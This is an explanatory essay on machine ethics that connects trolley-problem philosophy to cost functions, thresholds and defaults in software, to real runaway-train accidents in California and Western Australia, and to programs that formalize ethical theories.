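# Machine ethics in high-stakes decisions: runaway trains, hiring and building access

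## What machine ethics is and where a moral choice enters a machine

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose own decisions are morally acceptable. It grew out of computer ethics, which deals with how people use computers, and it borrows from moral philosophy, engineering, psychology and law. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) traces the name to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. Researchers held a symposium on the subject in 2005. Since then, software has taken over many decisions that can leave someone worse off, such as which way a vehicle goes in a crash, which job applicants a recruiter sees, and who may pass through a door.

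### A driverless train with people on both tracks

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) use driverless trains to pose the basic question of machine ethics. How should such a system compute where to steer an out-of-control train? If it has the information that five railway workers are on one track and a child is on the other, should that information affect the result? Driverless trains were by then common at airports and had begun to appear in the metro systems of London, Paris and Copenhagen, but they had no way of representing this question. Allen, Wallach and Smit wanted engineers to consider building systems that could.

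Ordinary product safety is not enough for complex autonomous systems. Allen and colleagues compared an autonomous system with a toaster. Nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, though its designers may be at fault, and perhaps nobody should blame a machine that causes harm in ignorance. But they argued that in a complex machine, this kind of blamelessness gives too little protection to the people the machine might hurt. Hundreds of engineers, often in different companies, build the parts of a modern system, possibly without any of them fully understanding how the whole will respond to new inputs. Designers cannot write a safeguard for a situation they have not foreseen, so the machine needs its own way to detect possible harm and choose its actions accordingly.

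Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are not persuaded. They point out that many technologies can injure people, and that the remedy has always been to add a safety feature, such as a lift door's sensor or a lawn mower's guard, or to limit where people use the technology, as when they keep chainsaws out of daycare centers. They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. Corti, for example, is a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator still makes the decision. If machine ethicists only want machines that do not hurt people, van Wynsberghe and Robbins add, they should call that goal safety, because ethics also covers rights, freedom and the good life.

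This dispute is partly about what counts as an artificial moral agent. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), in a reply defending machine ethics, include any machine whose makers designed it to avoid unethical consequences. On a generous reading, that includes the lift door. The rest of the dispute depends on the setting. Restricting the context works well for a chainsaw. It works less well for a train, which has to run where people are, and hardly at all for software that filters job applications, because its whole task is to make a morally loaded decision.

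### Foot's tram and Thomson's trolley

The train question is an old one in philosophy, known as the trolley problem. Railway staff have also had to answer it about real runaway trains. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. She compared the driver with a judge. Rioters hold five hostages and will kill them unless the court punishes someone for a certain crime. The judge does not know who did it, and can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot observed that although one death would save five people in both cases, we say without hesitation that the driver should steer toward the one man, while most of us are appalled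 at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

Foot used the pair to test the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists rely on. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees but does not intend, even where aiming at that harm would be wrong. The driver's plan would still work if the man on the track escaped by clinging to the tunnel wall, but the judge's plan fails unless his victim dies. Foot had once found this explanation conclusive, but gave it up. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The sixth patient's death would be a side effect, because it does nothing to save the others, yet making the gas still seems wrong.

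Her own answer relies on the idea that duties not to injure people (negative duties) are generally stricter than duties to help them (positive duties). The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge's choice is different because he would have to injure someone in order to help others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged this answer with a case in which the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing at the switch. The passer-by can throw the switch and kill one person, or do nothing and let five die. Thomson thought he may throw it, although the principle she attributed to Foot, that killing one is worse than letting five die, forbids it.

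In the footbridge case, a trolley is heading for five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. Everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong although, as before, one person would die instead of five. She proposed that a bystander may turn a trolley because he redirects an existing threat onto fewer people, by means that do not in themselves violate anyone's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge violates his rights even if the trolley misses him. Another possible explanation is that the push uses the man as a tool, an idea that goes back to Immanuel Kant. Thomson tested this explanation with a track that loops back on itself, so that the trolley will reach the five from the other side unless the body of a man on the loop stops it. The bystander needs the man in this case too, but she thought the bystander may still turn the trolley.

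Wallach reported in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that most people would switch the train, but only a small percentage would push the man. Thomson at first agreed with the majority about switching, but later changed her mind. In 2008 she gave the bystander another option, turning the trolley onto himself. According to Simkulet's *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (2013), she argued that he may decline to do so, but that it would then be indecent of him to force on the worker a sacrifice he was unwilling to make. She concluded that he must let the trolley run on. Other philosophers think her first view was right, and some hold that the bystander is obliged to switch, according to Lillehammer in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem* (2023).

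This literature shows engineers which details matter, though it doesn't give them a specification. A computer that drives the train is like Foot's driver, while one that only sets the switches is closer to Thomson's bystander. Foot's reasoning might therefore support turning the train in the first case but leave the second unclear. Thomson's later argument is harder to apply to a signalling computer, because the computer has no life of its own to sacrifice.

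### Outcomes, duties and Moor's four kinds of agent

Two families of ethical theory underlie the disagreements. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. The best-known version is utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest good for the greatest number. Duty-based, or deontological, theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. Both can approve of what Foot's driver does, but they disagree about the footbridge, where a strict consequentialist would push, other things being equal.

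According to *How ethical is your ethical robot*, an article on the robotics website Robohub, engineers can build consequentialist ethics into a robot more easily than duty-based ethics. A program can compare numbers once it has them, but Wallach doubted that the consequentialist calculation is practical at all, because it requires extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions. His doubt applies more to a household robot than to a train controller, which needs to look only a few seconds ahead. Programmers have tried both kinds of theory in software.

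Most machines contain no theory of ethics, but ethics still seems relevant to them. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) offers a classification that allows for this.

- An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar reduced the need to exploit children as riders.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. An aircraft device that warns the pilot of approaching ground is one.
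- An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor imagined a robot that decides whom to help first after a hurricane.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and free will, like a normal adult human.

Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, which he then considered futuristic. Language models can now write out a reasoned verdict on a triage case, though it is debatable whether they act *from* ethical principles, as Moor required, or only in line with them. Much of the software that controls brakes, ranks applicants or opens doors is simpler and belongs with the warning device or the camel jockey. People made the moral choices in it beforehand. Wallach noted that the values in such systems are largely those of the engineers who build them or the companies those engineers work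 for.

### Five places where the choice can sit

Some of those choices are made in setting a default, which is what a system does when power, data or instructions fail. The air brakes on most trains come on when the pressure in the brake pipe drops, so a burst hose stops the train. Somebody decided that an unwanted stop is better than a runaway train. Allen and colleagues raised the harder question of whether a machine should hand control to a human whenever every option it has might hurt someone. This can be less cautious than it sounds, because if the human needs ten seconds to react and the train arrives in five, handing over control amounts to staying on the current track.

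Designers can also write an explicit rule, which may be as specific as "Obey posted speed limits" or as abstract as "Never cause harm to a human being" (both examples are from Allen and colleagues). A program can check a vehicle's speed against a limit. The abstract rule gives no guidance when there are people on both tracks, and in other situations it can demand too much. Moor observed that Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, might oblige robots to roam the world looking for harm to prevent.

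A rule of this kind is a hard constraint, which the machine must never break. A soft constraint can give way to other goals, and engineers usually express it as a weight in a cost function. A cost function is a formula that gives each available action a number, and the machine takes the action with the lowest number. For a train, the formula might be minutes of delay multiplied by one weight, plus risk of injury multiplied by another. Whoever sets the two weights decides how many minutes of passengers' time justify a given risk to a track worker, even if nobody described the choice to them that way.

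A threshold is the score above which a system acts, for example by raising an alert or rejecting an applicant. The score may simply estimate how likely something is, but setting the threshold requires a judgment about how high that likelihood must be before the system acts.

The fifth place, a pattern learned from data, is the hardest to inspect. No programmer writes the rule; the software adjusts itself until its outputs fit a set of examples. If the examples are a company's past hiring decisions, the program will tend to reproduce the preferences of past recruiters, including some that nobody would have been willing to write down. The developers make the moral choice when they decide which examples to collect and what to count as success. Allen and colleagues thought that something like a child's moral development might be the most practical route to ethical machines, but noted that this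 process is unreliable even with children.

One product can contain all of these. A hiring filter, for example, may learn to score applicants from data, apply a threshold to the score, and have a default for applicants whose files it cannot read.

### Expected harm

In Foot's tram case, the man on the track is certain to die, though she remarked that in real life this would hardly ever be certain. Barbara Fried and other critics of the trolley literature object that it treats outcomes as fixed. Machines have to work with probabilities, and they usually do so by calculating expected harm, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, added up across all the possible harms.

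Suppose a train's brakes have failed. The five workers ahead are in the open and can hear the horn, so each has a 20% chance of dying if the train stays on the main line. The one worker on the branch line is in a tunnel and has a 90% chance of dying if the train goes that way. Taking the switch at speed also carries a 10% chance of a jolt that would seriously injure 20 passengers. In this example, a death counts as 1 and a serious injury as 0.1.

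- Stay on the track: 5 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.0
- Take the branch: (1 × 0.9 × 1) + (20 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1

The train should stay on course, toward the five people, although a simple headcount would favor the branch. If a serious injury is instead counted as 0.04 of a death, the branch total is 0.98 and the train should take the branch. The recommendation changes at 0.05, where twenty serious injuries count as much as one death. Measuring trains or tracks can't establish whether that is the right weighting.

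The sum also omits the difference between injuring people and failing to help them, so it would justify the choice of Foot's judge as readily as that of her driver. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argue, in Lillehammer's collection, that exposing someone to a risk is a kind of harm, which would add another term to the formula. A designer who wants to respect Foot's distinction can add a hard rule to the calculation, such as that the machine may never injure one person to help others, though Foot herself did not go as far as "never". The rule would rule out the judge's choice but leave the sum for the train unchanged, because a computer driving the train, like Foot's driver, puts people at risk of injury on either track.

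### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Colin Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card. When he tried it at a gas station near the Pacific coast, the pump rejected it. The purchase was almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no trail of payments leading there, which passed the threshold at which the card company's computer flagged an account as suspicious. He telephoned the company, and an employee listened to his story and removed the flag.

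This was a false positive, a case the system flagged even though there was no fraud. A false negative is a real fraud that the system misses. The number of each depends partly on the base rate, the share of a group that has the property the system is looking for. Suppose a company checks 10,000 payments and 100 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 1%. The software gives each payment a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

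| | Flag scores above 50 | Flag scores above 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 90 | 60 |
| Frauds missed (false negatives) | 10 | 40 |
| Honest payments flagged (false positives) | 495 | 99 |
| Honest payments accepted | 9,405 | 9,801 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 80 spares 396 honest customers and lets 30 more frauds through. Lowering it does the reverse. Better software can reduce both errors, but with given software the company can only trade one for the other. The lower threshold is worth having if one missed fraud is at least 13.2 times as bad as one wrongly blocked payment (396 divided by 30). That may well be true when the payment is for a tank of fuel. Allen and colleagues asked how we would feel if an automated medical system refused someone in our family a life-saving operation. A wrongful refusal there is far worse than a blocked fuel payment.

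How often the software's flags are correct depends on the base rate, the share of payments that are fraudulent. At the threshold of 50, it catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags only 5% of honest payments. But about 85% of the payments it flags (495 of 585) are honest, because honest payments are so much more common. In a group where 10% of payments are fraudulent, the same software would flag 900 frauds and 450 honest payments out of 10,000, so two flags in three would be correct. An employee who learned to trust its flags in this second group would usually be wrong to trust them in the first.

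## Two runaway trains and the people who chose where they crashed

Foot's tram driver knew how many people stood on each track, but railway staff who have had to steer real runaway trains knew much less, and some of what they believed was false. Two accidents show this, in California in 2003 and Western Australia in 2018. In both, people in a distant control room sent a train with nobody aboard onto a track where it derailed. Smith (2026), in *Investigation launched after runaway coal train incident in Hunter Valley*, reported that Australian rail safety officials were investigating a more recent runaway by a fully loaded coal train.

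### Commerce, California

On the morning of June 20, 2003, a Union Pacific freight crew left 31 cars on a siding at Montclair, about 30 miles east of Los Angeles. Most carried lumber, and together they weighed 3,881 tons. When the crew uncoupled its locomotives, the air brakes on the cars came on automatically. A second crew then walked along releasing the brakes so that it could sort the cars in the yard. It had not yet attached its locomotive at the downhill end, and nobody had set the handbrakes, although company rules required it. The cars began to roll, and a trainman ran after them but could not catch up.

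The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed what followed in its *Railroad Accident Brief* of April 2004. At about 11:33 the second crew's engineer phoned the dispatcher, got her voice mail, and then reached her by emergency radio. A minute later the cars were on the main line to Los Angeles. Union Pacific's dispatchers in San Bernardino controlled that line's switches remotely, so they could choose the cars' route but could not stop them.

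One of the managers asked whether to send a locomotive after the cars, and the chief dispatcher told him to wait. The dispatcher was probably right, at least by then. An NTSB investigator said in the Los Angeles Times' *Rail Yard Was Only Shot to Stop Runaway Train* that a chase would have been "a death wish" once the cars had left the yard. In 1990, after 14 cars ran away from another yard nearby, railroad staff parked three locomotives in their path. Nobody was hurt, but nine cars flipped off the tracks and seven homes were damaged.

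That left the switches. The line offered five routes, and the managers knew of a danger on each.

| Route | Danger |
|---|---|
| Branch line, leaving the main line 4 miles before Commerce | Crosses two tracks of another railroad, used by fast freight trains and by Amtrak and Metrolink passenger trains |
| Main track 1 (straight on) | Leads to Union Pacific's Los Angeles yard, with a Metrolink passenger train on the same track |
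| Main track 2 | Head-on collision with a 93-car train that included cars of liquefied petroleum gas and chlorine residue |
| Main track 3 | Head-on collision with a crew moving cars, and a fuel storage facility near the track |
| House Track 4, a side track in Commerce | Clear of trains, but with a 15 mph limit at the switch and houses beside the railroad |

At 11:50 the chief dispatcher chose House Track 4, saying "there's no place else to go." He later told investigators that four tracks ran side by side there, which gave the cars a wide strip of railroad land to derail on. Twenty-eight of the 31 cars derailed at the switch at 11:58. The first six stayed on railroad land, but four of the cars behind them left it and hit houses. The crash destroyed three homes and damaged five. Thirteen people had minor injuries, and about 150 had to leave the area because the wreck broke gas and water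 lines.

### What the dispatchers got wrong

The most basic mistake was that nobody in the dispatching office knew the main line ran downhill. They expected the cars to roll slowly to a stop, and the chief dispatcher even had a switch at Montclair reset in case the cars came back into the yard. The line descended most of the way to Los Angeles, at gradients between 0.24% and 1.01%. A 1% slope is hard to see, but it is steep enough to make a rolling train speed up. Gravity pulls a car down it with a force equal to 1% of the car's weight, and the rolling resistance of steel wheels is perhaps a sixth of that. The car therefore gains about 11 mph every minute until air resistance starts to matter.

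They were also wrong about the speed. The Los Angeles Times reported that at 11:41, police officers at a crossing in Pomona saw the cars pass without a locomotive and estimated their speed at more than 60 mph. The officers called a Union Pacific number posted at the crossing, and a call center in St. Louis passed the news on, but the NTSB account of that call doesn't include a speed. At 11:52, after the chief dispatcher had made his choice, a track worker gave the dispatchers an estimate of "50 or 60" mph. At 11:54, a trackside detector broadcast a speed of 86 mph. The detector could broadcast the speed only after the last car had passed, so the front of the runaway was already well beyond it.

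Some rail workers did not believe that the dispatchers were so badly informed. "They know how fast those trains are going, all the time," one Union Pacific engineer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Train's Speed at Issue*. The NTSB did not make that claim, but it calculated a top speed of 95 mph from the times the cars passed control points on the line. The cars covered 28 miles in 24 minutes, an average of 70 mph, and someone in the office could perhaps have done similar arithmetic during the emergency.

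The managers also believed that the Metrolink train on main track 1 was about 2 miles beyond Commerce, when it was about 13 miles away. At 80 mph, the extra 11 miles would have given them roughly eight more minutes to stop that train and get its passengers off. The managers therefore rejected main track 1 partly because of a danger they had overestimated. It may still not have been the better choice, because the cars would have been heading for the Los Angeles yard and a busy junction south of downtown.

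A computer minimizing expected harm would have made the same mistakes if it had started from the same beliefs. To do better, it would have needed a table of track gradients, a running estimate of the cars' speed and the correct position of every train, all of which ordinary engineering can provide.

### Whether anyone expected the derailment

Two days after the accident, a Union Pacific litigation manager, Gil Torres, told the Associated Press that "nobody even believed that it was going to derail where it derailed." He said officials had thought they could move the cars safely onto a track leading past the Commerce yard. The next day, company officials told the Los Angeles Times that the dispatchers had thought the cars were moving slowly enough to take the side track without derailing.

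The NTSB, however, concluded in its brief that the managers knew the cars would probably derail, because of their speed and the 15 mph limit at the switch. This is more believable, because the chief dispatcher preferred House Track 4 for the width of the railroad land around it, which would matter only if he thought a derailment was likely. He may have expected a slower one. A car at 86 mph has about two and a half times the energy of a car at 55 mph, and travels correspondingly further when it leaves the rails.

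In Foot's terms, the people in the houses were like the one man on the tram driver's other track. The plan didn't depend on hitting them and would have worked better if every car had stayed on railroad land. But unlike Foot's driver, the dispatchers did not know that anyone would be hit.

Some union members told the Los Angeles Times that Union Pacific should have diverted the cars toward Santa Fe Springs, where they could have derailed away from homes. This appears to be the branch line in the table, which the cars passed about three minutes before they crashed, so the option was still open at 11:50. Union Pacific replied that the rail yard there contained hazardous materials and fuel. The NTSB mentioned a different danger on the branch, the crossing with the other railroad. How serious that was depended on whether a train was at the crossing at that minute, which the NTSB did not say, so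 the critics may have been right. The NTSB did not rule on the choice of route. It blamed the two crews for not securing the cars and Union Pacific for not enforcing its own rules.

Nobody warned the people of Commerce. The dispatching supervisors told the NTSB that they kept gathering information because they were unsure what the cars would do, and the railroad said there wasn't enough time. The crash came eight minutes after the decision, which was too little time to evacuate a neighborhood but might have been enough to get some people out of the houses nearest the track.

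By August 2003, California legislators were considering a remedy, *AB 1618* (2003), which dealt with how railroads should alert the authorities to a runaway. The resulting law, *Public Utilities Code section 7661* (published by Public.Law), requires a railroad to promptly notify the state's emergency office, the highway patrol and county safety agencies of any runaway train that threatens the public.

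### Derails

A derail could have spared the dispatchers the decision. It is a fairly simple track device that lets trains pass in one position and guides any rail vehicle off the rails in the other. The NTSB noted that there were derails at places like Montclair, but that siding had none at its end. After the accident, Union Pacific installed one there and on every similar siding where it might store cars on a slope of 0.5% or more. It chose a type that resembles an ordinary switch with no track beyond it.

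Whoever installs a derail decides in advance where escaped cars will crash. The cars will derail at the edge of the yard, at low speed, every time, even when the line beyond is empty. Because the derail is a default, nobody has to work out the slope, the speed or the position of any passenger train when cars escape. A derail can also hurt people. If the trainman at Montclair had managed to climb aboard to set the handbrakes, a derail would have thrown the car off the rails with him on it. But the engineer who picks the spot can take months to choose one away from houses.

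Union Pacific also gave each dispatcher in San Bernardino a chart of the gradients and training in how to read it. Across its network, it introduced runaway drills and a written procedure that includes promptly calling the local emergency services.

### A brake designed to release after 60 minutes

A default caused the runaway in the Australian accident. On November 5, 2018, the mining company BHP was running an ore train through the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, to the coast at Port Hedland. The train had one driver and 268 cars, weighed about 42,500 tonnes and was 2.86 km long. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its investigation as *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022).

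The train had two brake systems. In the older one, the brakes come on when air pressure drops in a pipe that runs the length of the train. BHP had added an electronic system, which sends commands along a cable to a control device on each car while the pipe stays full of air. It applies all the brakes at once and stops the train in a shorter distance. At about 3:38 a.m., a cable connector near the front disconnected. The devices behind it lost contact with the lead locomotive and applied the brakes, stopping the train on a 1.5% downhill slope.

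These devices were now running on batteries. BHP's equipment followed an American industry standard under which each device shuts down an hour after it loses power and contact, to save its battery when the train is parked or the car is disconnected. When it shuts down, it releases its brake, leaving only the air system to hold the car. That is safe if the pipe is empty, but on this train the pipe was full, so the air system was not holding the brakes on.

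The driver should have moved the brake handle to its emergency position to empty the pipe before leaving the cab, but did not. BHP's instructions included this step but did not properly explain why it mattered, and several other drivers had made a similar error. The driver then walked along the train in the dark, tightening handbrakes one car at a time. Maintenance workers came to help but started on the wrong train. At 4:38 the brakes released on most of the cars, and shortly afterwards the train rolled away with nobody on board.

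Air brakes normally stop the train when something fails, but the 60-minute rule reverses that default. There were good reasons for the rule, to do with parked cars and batteries, and it does no harm as long as someone has emptied the brake pipe. BHP could not say exactly how long its batteries lasted, but the ATSB understood that they lasted much longer than an hour. A brake that held until the battery ran low would have given the driver more time.

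BHP's controllers in Perth also acted on false beliefs. They set a signal to red and expected the automatic train protection to stop the train. This system brakes a train that passes a red signal, goes too fast or moves when it should be standing still. It detected the runaway and sent a brake request, but it could do this only through the electronic system and could not empty the pipe. The train passed the red signal at about 80 km/h.

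The controllers then thought the runaway train would stop on the rising track before Woodstock, about 57 km from where it had started. By that point it had reached 162 km/h. The climb slowed it, but the line then fell again and it picked up speed. Meanwhile, the controllers told the drivers of three trains further along to stop, get out and move to safety. The runaway passed one of those trains on the neighboring track at about 130 km/h.

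At 5:20 the controllers set the switches at Turner to derail the train by sending it across from one track to the other. It reached the first crossover six minutes later at 144 km/h, after a run of 91 km. The derailment destroyed two locomotives, 245 cars and 2 km of track, but hurt nobody. The ATSB concluded that once the train began to roll, derailing it was the only way to stop it.

This was the same maneuver as at Commerce, at a similar speed but with a much heavier train. It turned out better mainly because nobody lived next to the track, though the controllers had also cleared the drivers out of the way. As at Commerce, the people in charge alerted their own staff but not outsiders. They did not warn Fortescue Metals Group, whose neighboring railway crosses BHP's line on bridges at two places along the runaway's route. BHP's risk assessments had recognized that a speeding train could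 derail and damage such a bridge. The agreement between the companies covered accidents but did not mention a runaway still in progress.

Before they leave the cab, BHP's drivers must now fill in a form confirming that the pipe is empty and check it with a colleague by radio. The company also developed software that lets the automatic protection use every braking system on the train, and by January 2022 it was installing the software across its fleet.

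### How driverless trains see and stop

Some railways run trains without a driver on purpose. *Acceptability of Autonomous Trains in Europe*, by Borsci, Kusumastuti and colleagues, describes the industry's four grades of automation above manual driving. At grade 2, the train runs itself between stations with a driver in the cab. Grade 3 has no driver but keeps staff on board, and grade 4 needs no staff on board. Grades 3 and 4 are common on metros and airport shuttles, where tunnels, fences and platform doors can largely keep people off the track. They are rarer on open lines, where the best-known example is AutoHaul, which the mining company Rio Tinto uses for its ore trains in the Pilbara.

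On an open line, a train has to detect obstacles from much further away than a car does. A vehicle's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. If a car brakes at 7 m/s² and a train, with steel wheels on steel rails, at 0.7 m/s², then from 100 km/h the car stops in 55 meters and the train in about 550, a distance that may well extend around a bend. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) calls obstacle detection for rail underdeveloped compared with that for cars. One reason is that the hazards include fallen trees and rocks, which seldom appear in images collected on roads.

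European rules simplify approval for a computer vision system if it performs similarly to the driver it replaces, but nobody has measured drivers' performance very well. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) gathered the published data on how quickly, and at what distance, drivers notice obstacles of various sizes and colors. They found that a shortage of such data made human performance hard to quantify.

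After noticing an object, a driver or machine must also judge whether it is dangerous. According to *Beyond object identification* (2024), a study of how train drivers judge collision risk, every simple rule fails. Even a small object can be dangerous, and some drivers concluded that a small yellow one on the rail was a brake shoe, which might derail the train. Drivers also consider whether a person near the track has seen the train, which is less likely if the person is wearing a hood. The study argued that labeled pictures cannot convey such things to a machine. That objection is probably weaker now that AI models can reason in words about what someone in a picture can see, but a railway would still need evidence that they do this reliably from half a kilometer away.

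A train cannot steer, so when its computer detects someone on the track, the main thing it can do is brake, whether for one person or five. The choice between victims in Foot's example belongs to whoever controls the switches, which at Commerce and in the Pilbara meant people in an office. No railway seems to have handed that choice to software.

### Rio Tinto's collision in May 2024

Shortly after midnight on May 13, 2024, one of Rio Tinto's driverless trains ran into another that had broken down. The most detailed account comes from the workers' side, in the Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024). The evening before, a driverless train had come apart on the crest of a hill, leaving 222 loaded cars on the line. Six workers were coupling a rescue locomotive to the northern end of the cars when a mayday call came over the radio. About ten minutes later,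 a second driverless train hit the southern end.

The union believes the controllers sent a command to the wrong train. This command, the "On-Site" override, lets a rescue locomotive with a driver approach a disabled train. A driver aboard the train that received it would have had 30 seconds to respond before the brakes came on, but this train had no driver. The union also says a supervisor has to approve the command before a controller can issue it, so if its account is correct, two people missed the mistake.

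Other accounts differ. The rail safety regulator first said that the recovery train had reportedly hit the train it was sent to fetch, according to Mining Weekly's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia*. Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* later described a driverless train crashing into the rear of a stationary one, which fits the union's version better. The regulator was still investigating at that point, so the explanation about the override relies mainly on the union's account. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reports that Rio Tinto did suspend the override, but said it was confident that AutoHaul, its signalling and its procedures were safe.

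Rio Tinto also said that nobody had been in the vicinity, which the union called untrue. They may partly disagree about what distance counts as "in the vicinity". If Rio Tinto's cars are about as long as BHP's, the workers were more than 2 km from the impact, but they were repairing the train that was hit. A train can break anywhere along its length, as the union pointed out, so on another night the repair might have been at the end that was hit.

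### What European passengers want

Borsci and colleagues surveyed 519 people in 23 European countries between May and September 2025. They asked which grade of train automation people would choose. Only 7% chose trains with no staff at all, while 47% chose driverless trains with staff on board, 36% chose automatic trains with a driver in the cab, and 10% chose the lowest grade. On a scale of importance from 1 to 5, respondents rated having an attendant on board who could take over the driving at 3.95 on average, and having robots on board as a source of information at 2.77.

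The respondents were not especially hostile to automation. Asked only who should drive, 53% had no preference, 35% wanted a human and 12% wanted a driverless train. The sample is not representative of Europe, since almost half lived in southern Europe, 61% were men, and most came from a paid online panel. The figures suggest that people who accept driverless trains often still want somebody aboard.

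How much that person could do depends on the emergency. Someone in the cab of BHP's train could probably have stopped it early in the runaway by moving the brake handle to the emergency position. On Rio Tinto's train, if the union is right, a driver would have had half a minute to query a command that made no sense. The runaway at Commerce had no cab, and the only useful controls were the switches in San Bernardino.

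## Programs written to solve the runaway-train problem

Railways have left the choice between victims to people, but researchers have designed programs to make that choice in imagined emergencies. Most of these researchers started with an ethical theory, put it in a form a computer can process, and then looked at which choice followed from it.

### A track controller with four theories

Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, gave the runaway-train decision to an automatic track management system. A train with failed brakes is heading for five people, and there is no time to warn anybody. The system can switch the train onto a track where one worker is doing maintenance, or it can do nothing.

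Rautenbach and Keet argued that a machine with only one ethical theory would act against the views of everyone who holds a different one. They wanted people and businesses to be able to choose the theory. In this example the system acts for the train company, and its decision depends on which of four theories the company has chosen.

| Theory | Premises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | All six people want to live; abstaining kills five and switching kills one | Switch |
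| Egoism (the company's) | The company should protect its profits; five deaths would harm them more than one | Switch |
| Divine command theory | Killing is wrong; switching kills the worker directly | Abstain |
| Kantianism | Treating a person merely as a means is wrong; switching treats the worker that way | Abstain |

Egoists hold that the right action is the one that serves the agent's own interests. Rautenbach and Keet took a company's interests to be social welfare, environmental protection and profit, and reasoned that five deaths would make a much worse headline than one. Egoism and utilitarianism therefore agree here partly because of likely press coverage. The two theories might disagree if the five were trespassers and the one was a child.

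Under divine command theory, an action is right if God wills it. Rautenbach and Keet used the Ten Commandments as the statement of God's will. They acknowledged that abstaining from action could also count, less directly, as killing, but they considered only direct causes.

Rautenbach and Keet argued for these verdicts in ordinary prose and did not compute them. They wrote each theory as a short file in XML, a standard format for structured data, but a separate program would have to read the file and reason from it, and their model does not include one. The file for divine command theory lists six principles, one of which marks killing as bad. It also records whom the machine acts for, which beings matter morally, and whether the theory judges actions by their consequences. Rautenbach and Keet warned that reversing this last setting could lead to four more deaths in the trolley case. If two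 principles conflict, the system is supposed to tell the user that it cannot decide, which would be little help in an emergency like the trolley case.

### Whether the worker is a means

The Kantian verdict depends on the claim that switching uses the worker as a means of saving the five. If he had gone home early, the system would still switch the train onto the empty track, and all five would live. His presence contributes nothing to the rescue, so the system harms him without using him. This reason for abstaining therefore fails, though a Kantian might have another.

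Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned this kind of test into code. Under their "but-for" definition of cause, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. A person counts as a means if something the action causes both affects that person and brings about one of the action's goals. A person counts as an end if at least one goal benefits them and none harms them. The program permits an action if everyone who is a means is also an end.

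In the trolley model, the goal of pulling the lever is the survival of the five people on the main track. If the sixth person, on the other track, also survived, the five would still be alive, so his death does not cause their survival. He is therefore not a means to that goal, and the program permits pulling the lever.

Lindner and Bentzen offered a broader definition, in which a person is a means if a direct consequence of the action affects them. The sixth person then counts as a means, and because none of the goals benefits him, the program forbids pulling the lever. Rautenbach and Keet reached the same verdict. But Lindner and Bentzen thought the narrower definition was probably closer to what people ordinarily mean, and left the choice to whoever builds the model.

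The person who lists the goals has just as much influence. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. The program forbids this because Bob treats Alice as a means and not an end, even though everyone is better off. If the programmer adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the program permits the same gift.

Being permitted to pull the lever does not mean being required to pull it. Lindner and Bentzen found that their formula even permits a bystander to ignore a drowning woman, because he does not use her for anything. They therefore added a rule that requires choosing, among the permitted actions, the one whose goals benefit the most people. With the narrower definition, this rule would require a Kantian track controller to pull the lever.

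### The doctrine of double effect as a program

Foot had used her tram driver case to test the doctrine of double effect, which is stricter about intended harm than about harm that is foreseen but not intended. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote the doctrine in a logical language that can express what an agent knows, intends and ought to do. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then checks whether an action meets the doctrine's conditions.

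| | In words | In symbols (simplified) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | No rule forbids the action | Γ ⊬ O(¬α) |
| F2 | The good effects outweigh the bad by more than a set amount | Γ ⊢ Σμ > γ |
| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect | Γ ⊢ I(good) |
| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(bad) |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬(bad ▷ good) |
| F5 | The agent would rather not have to act | Left for future work |

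Γ stands for the formulas that describe the situation. ⊢ means the prover can derive something from them, and ⊬ means it cannot. α is the action, O means "the agent ought", and I means "the agent intends". Σμ is the total value of the effects, γ is the set amount, and ▷ means "is a means to". The published version of F1 has an extra negation sign before the O, which would let forbidden actions pass and is presumably a slip.

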